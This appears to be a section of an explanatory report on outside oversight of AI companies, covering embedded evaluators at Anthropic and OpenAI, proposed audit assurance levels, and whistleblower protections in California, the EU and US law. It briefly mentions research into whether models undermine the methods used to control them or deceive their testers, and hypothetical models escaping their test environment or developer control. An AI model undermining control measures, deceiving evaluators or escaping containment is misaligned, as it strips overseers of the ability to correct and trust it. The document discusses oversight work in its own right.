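Arbiters can also leak secrets. If each of METR's six staff at Anthropic has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 94%. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It lets only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR (2026) also disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models, and in May, others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses.

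### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

Each organization has a different job:

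- Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods that people use to control them. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run.
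- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside the models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought its role resembled contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce isn't taking payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing and has to approve the staff. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The agreement bars them from publishing results about such models, but they will give their complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

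Of all the restrictions, that one matters most for the warnings insiders gave in November about unreleased models. Transluce could tell the board's committee whether an internal model was as hard to control as those insiders claimed or the fears were exaggerated, but it couldn't tell the public.

Apollo has somewhat better terms for reporting bad news. In statements Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo says OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but can't request them merely because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

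Employees' statements are worth checking, since an engineer may misremember a test or know only part of the story. But OpenAI could use the rule to keep a true and embarrassing statement out of a report. A refusal is weak evidence that something is wrong, because a company might also refuse to confirm a rumor that nobody had time to investigate.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI had broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for outside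 evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Nightingale researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

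Outsiders can't tell who is right about the agreement. But they know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions. An arbiter that can't publish the evidence can at least warn people not to read too much into its verdict.

### Government testers

A government can test models without relying on AI companies for income. The UK's AI Security Institute, which confirmed much of Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview, is publicly funded, employs its own technical staff and has access to some models before release. It can also use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which a nonprofit usually can't.

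The institute has mostly relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It isn't a regulator, and it said when it began that its tests weren't meant to certify any system as safe. It also has interests of its own, because ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain may not welcome an alarming report.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. But these powers apply to models on the European market, so they may be of little use for examining an unreleased model that a company keeps in San Francisco.

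| What an arbiter needs | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Long experience of measuring AI abilities | Specialists in deception, monitoring and model internals | Large technical staff, with access to classified expertise |
| Access | Employee-like, but not unrestricted | Selected models, records and people | Models that companies agree to share |
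| Independence | No payment for its November assessment, but social ties to staff | Varies; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | Public money, but answers to ministers |
| Freedom to report bad news | No veto, but Anthropic can redact evidence | Redactions, delays and, for Transluce, silence about internal models | Can publish, but companies could stop cooperating |

These arbiters are also less independent than they appear in the table. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, is a partner of the UK institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR has a blind spot, several organizations may share it, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

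### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a more systematic arrangement, in which independent auditors would use confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims, much as accountants check financial statements. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, because a model can do harm before its release.

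Brundage and colleagues defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can vouch for little beyond a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company.

| Level | What the auditors do | What an outsider could reasonably believe afterwards |
|---|---|---|
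| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | The system is as the auditors describe it, if the company told them the truth |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider the company as a whole | The company's main claims are probably accurate, unless it hid something deliberately |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted; not yet feasible | The claims would probably hold up even if parts of the company's account were unreliable |
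| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception; not yet feasible | The company isn't hiding anything large enough to change the conclusion |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and internal data, but the November assessment covered one question rather than the whole company. METR has generally avoided claiming to be an auditor.

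The levels help in judging insiders' warnings because they separate honest error from deception. An AAL-1 audit could reveal that a company had misread its own test results. It would do much less to reassure someone who suspected executives of hiding a dangerous model. Only AAL-4 is meant to address that suspicion, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They proposed standard terms, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, new ways of paying auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. They modeled that body on the board the United States set up in 2002 to oversee accounting firms, after Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that might do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and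 Transluce. These organizations would benefit from more demand for audits, though some of the proposed rules would make their work harder.

An audit at any level would still provide little evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the proposed audits check claims about a company's systems and practices. Brundage and colleagues also warned that a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change. A forecast for 2031 depends on years of future changes.

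### Employees who want to warn the public

Arbiters usually enter a company at its executives' invitation, so an employee who disagrees with the executives needs another way to get a secret warning to someone who can judge it.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed couldn't reveal that the agreement existed. Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

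Until then, silence from former OpenAI staff had been weak evidence that they had no concerns, because some may have kept quiet to protect most of their savings.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to let staff who protect trade secrets raise concerns publicly, and not to punish people for publishing confidential information about risks if other channels had failed.

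The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. This is a particular problem for forecasts, because it isn't illegal for a company to be three years from AGI.

Ending agreements not to criticize a company is also only a partial solution. Former employees could then announce that AGI is near, but they may still have to keep the evidence confidential. The public would hear more warnings, many of them impossible to check.

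#### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

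The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A researcher who makes models more capable may know more about timelines but not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report suspected illegal acts.

The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that certain kinds of incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who reports that a current model keeps escaping its test environment might well qualify, but one who reports only that AGI will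 probably arrive by 2029 almost certainly wouldn't.

The public will learn little about individual reports, which are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary that combines information from the reports. The public might learn from it that the number of reports had tripled, but not whether the reports were right.

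#### The European Union

In November 2025 the European AI Office opened an online channel where people can anonymously report suspected violations of the AI Act. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report them. Authorities normally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

The directive covers only breaches, whether they have already happened or are very likely to happen. A forecast would therefore count only as part of a report of a breach, such as a company's failure to assess a risk that the AI Act requires it to assess.

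The directive lets people go public if they have reported a breach and the authorities haven't acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. These terms are unusually generous, but they may do little for an employee in California whose employer and contract are both American.

#### A federal bill and securities law

US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The pending bill would protect people who report to federal agencies, Congress or their own managers. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

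That last category would help employees who think a company is ignoring a danger that no law yet covers, the main gap the 2024 letter described. A forecast might count if an employee could connect it to a particular danger. "The next training run will probably produce a model we can't contain" is much closer to the bill's wording than "AGI is five years away".

Securities law gives employees another route now that Anthropic has listed its shares. Even a private company can't use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Someone whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10–30% of the money. At a listed company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

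This law concerns what a company tells investors, not whether its products are dangerous. But it can apply indirectly to forecasts. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare that an honestly held opinion in a share-offering document can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If a company told investors that it expected to be able to control its models for the next five years, but didn't mention that its own safety team had concluded otherwise, an employee could reasonably report that to the SEC.

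A company can protect itself by warning investors about nearly everything. Broad warnings of catastrophe in an offering document may reflect this legal caution, so they are weak evidence of what executives expect. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so the public usually learns of a report only if the agency brings a case.

| Channel | Who can receive the report | Would a forecast count? | What the public learns |
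|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | Only as part of a specific and substantial danger | A yearly anonymous summary |
| EU channels | The AI Office and national authorities | Only if it bears on a breach of EU law | Usually only any public enforcement |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Possibly, if the company is ignoring a specific danger | Whatever the recipient publishes |
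| US securities law | The SEC; for listed companies, also managers, other agencies and Congress | Only if the company misled investors about it | Usually only cases that the SEC brings |

These laws mostly send reports to officials, who may have the power to investigate but not the expertise to judge an argument about AI timelines. The independent expert organization described in the 2024 letter would be better suited to judging one. At Anthropic, METR's staff could come close to filling that role, since they can talk to employees and the company can't veto their reports. At OpenAI, an employee who isn't on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. An employee whose secret warning is about OpenAI's executives would probably be safer going to the attorney general.
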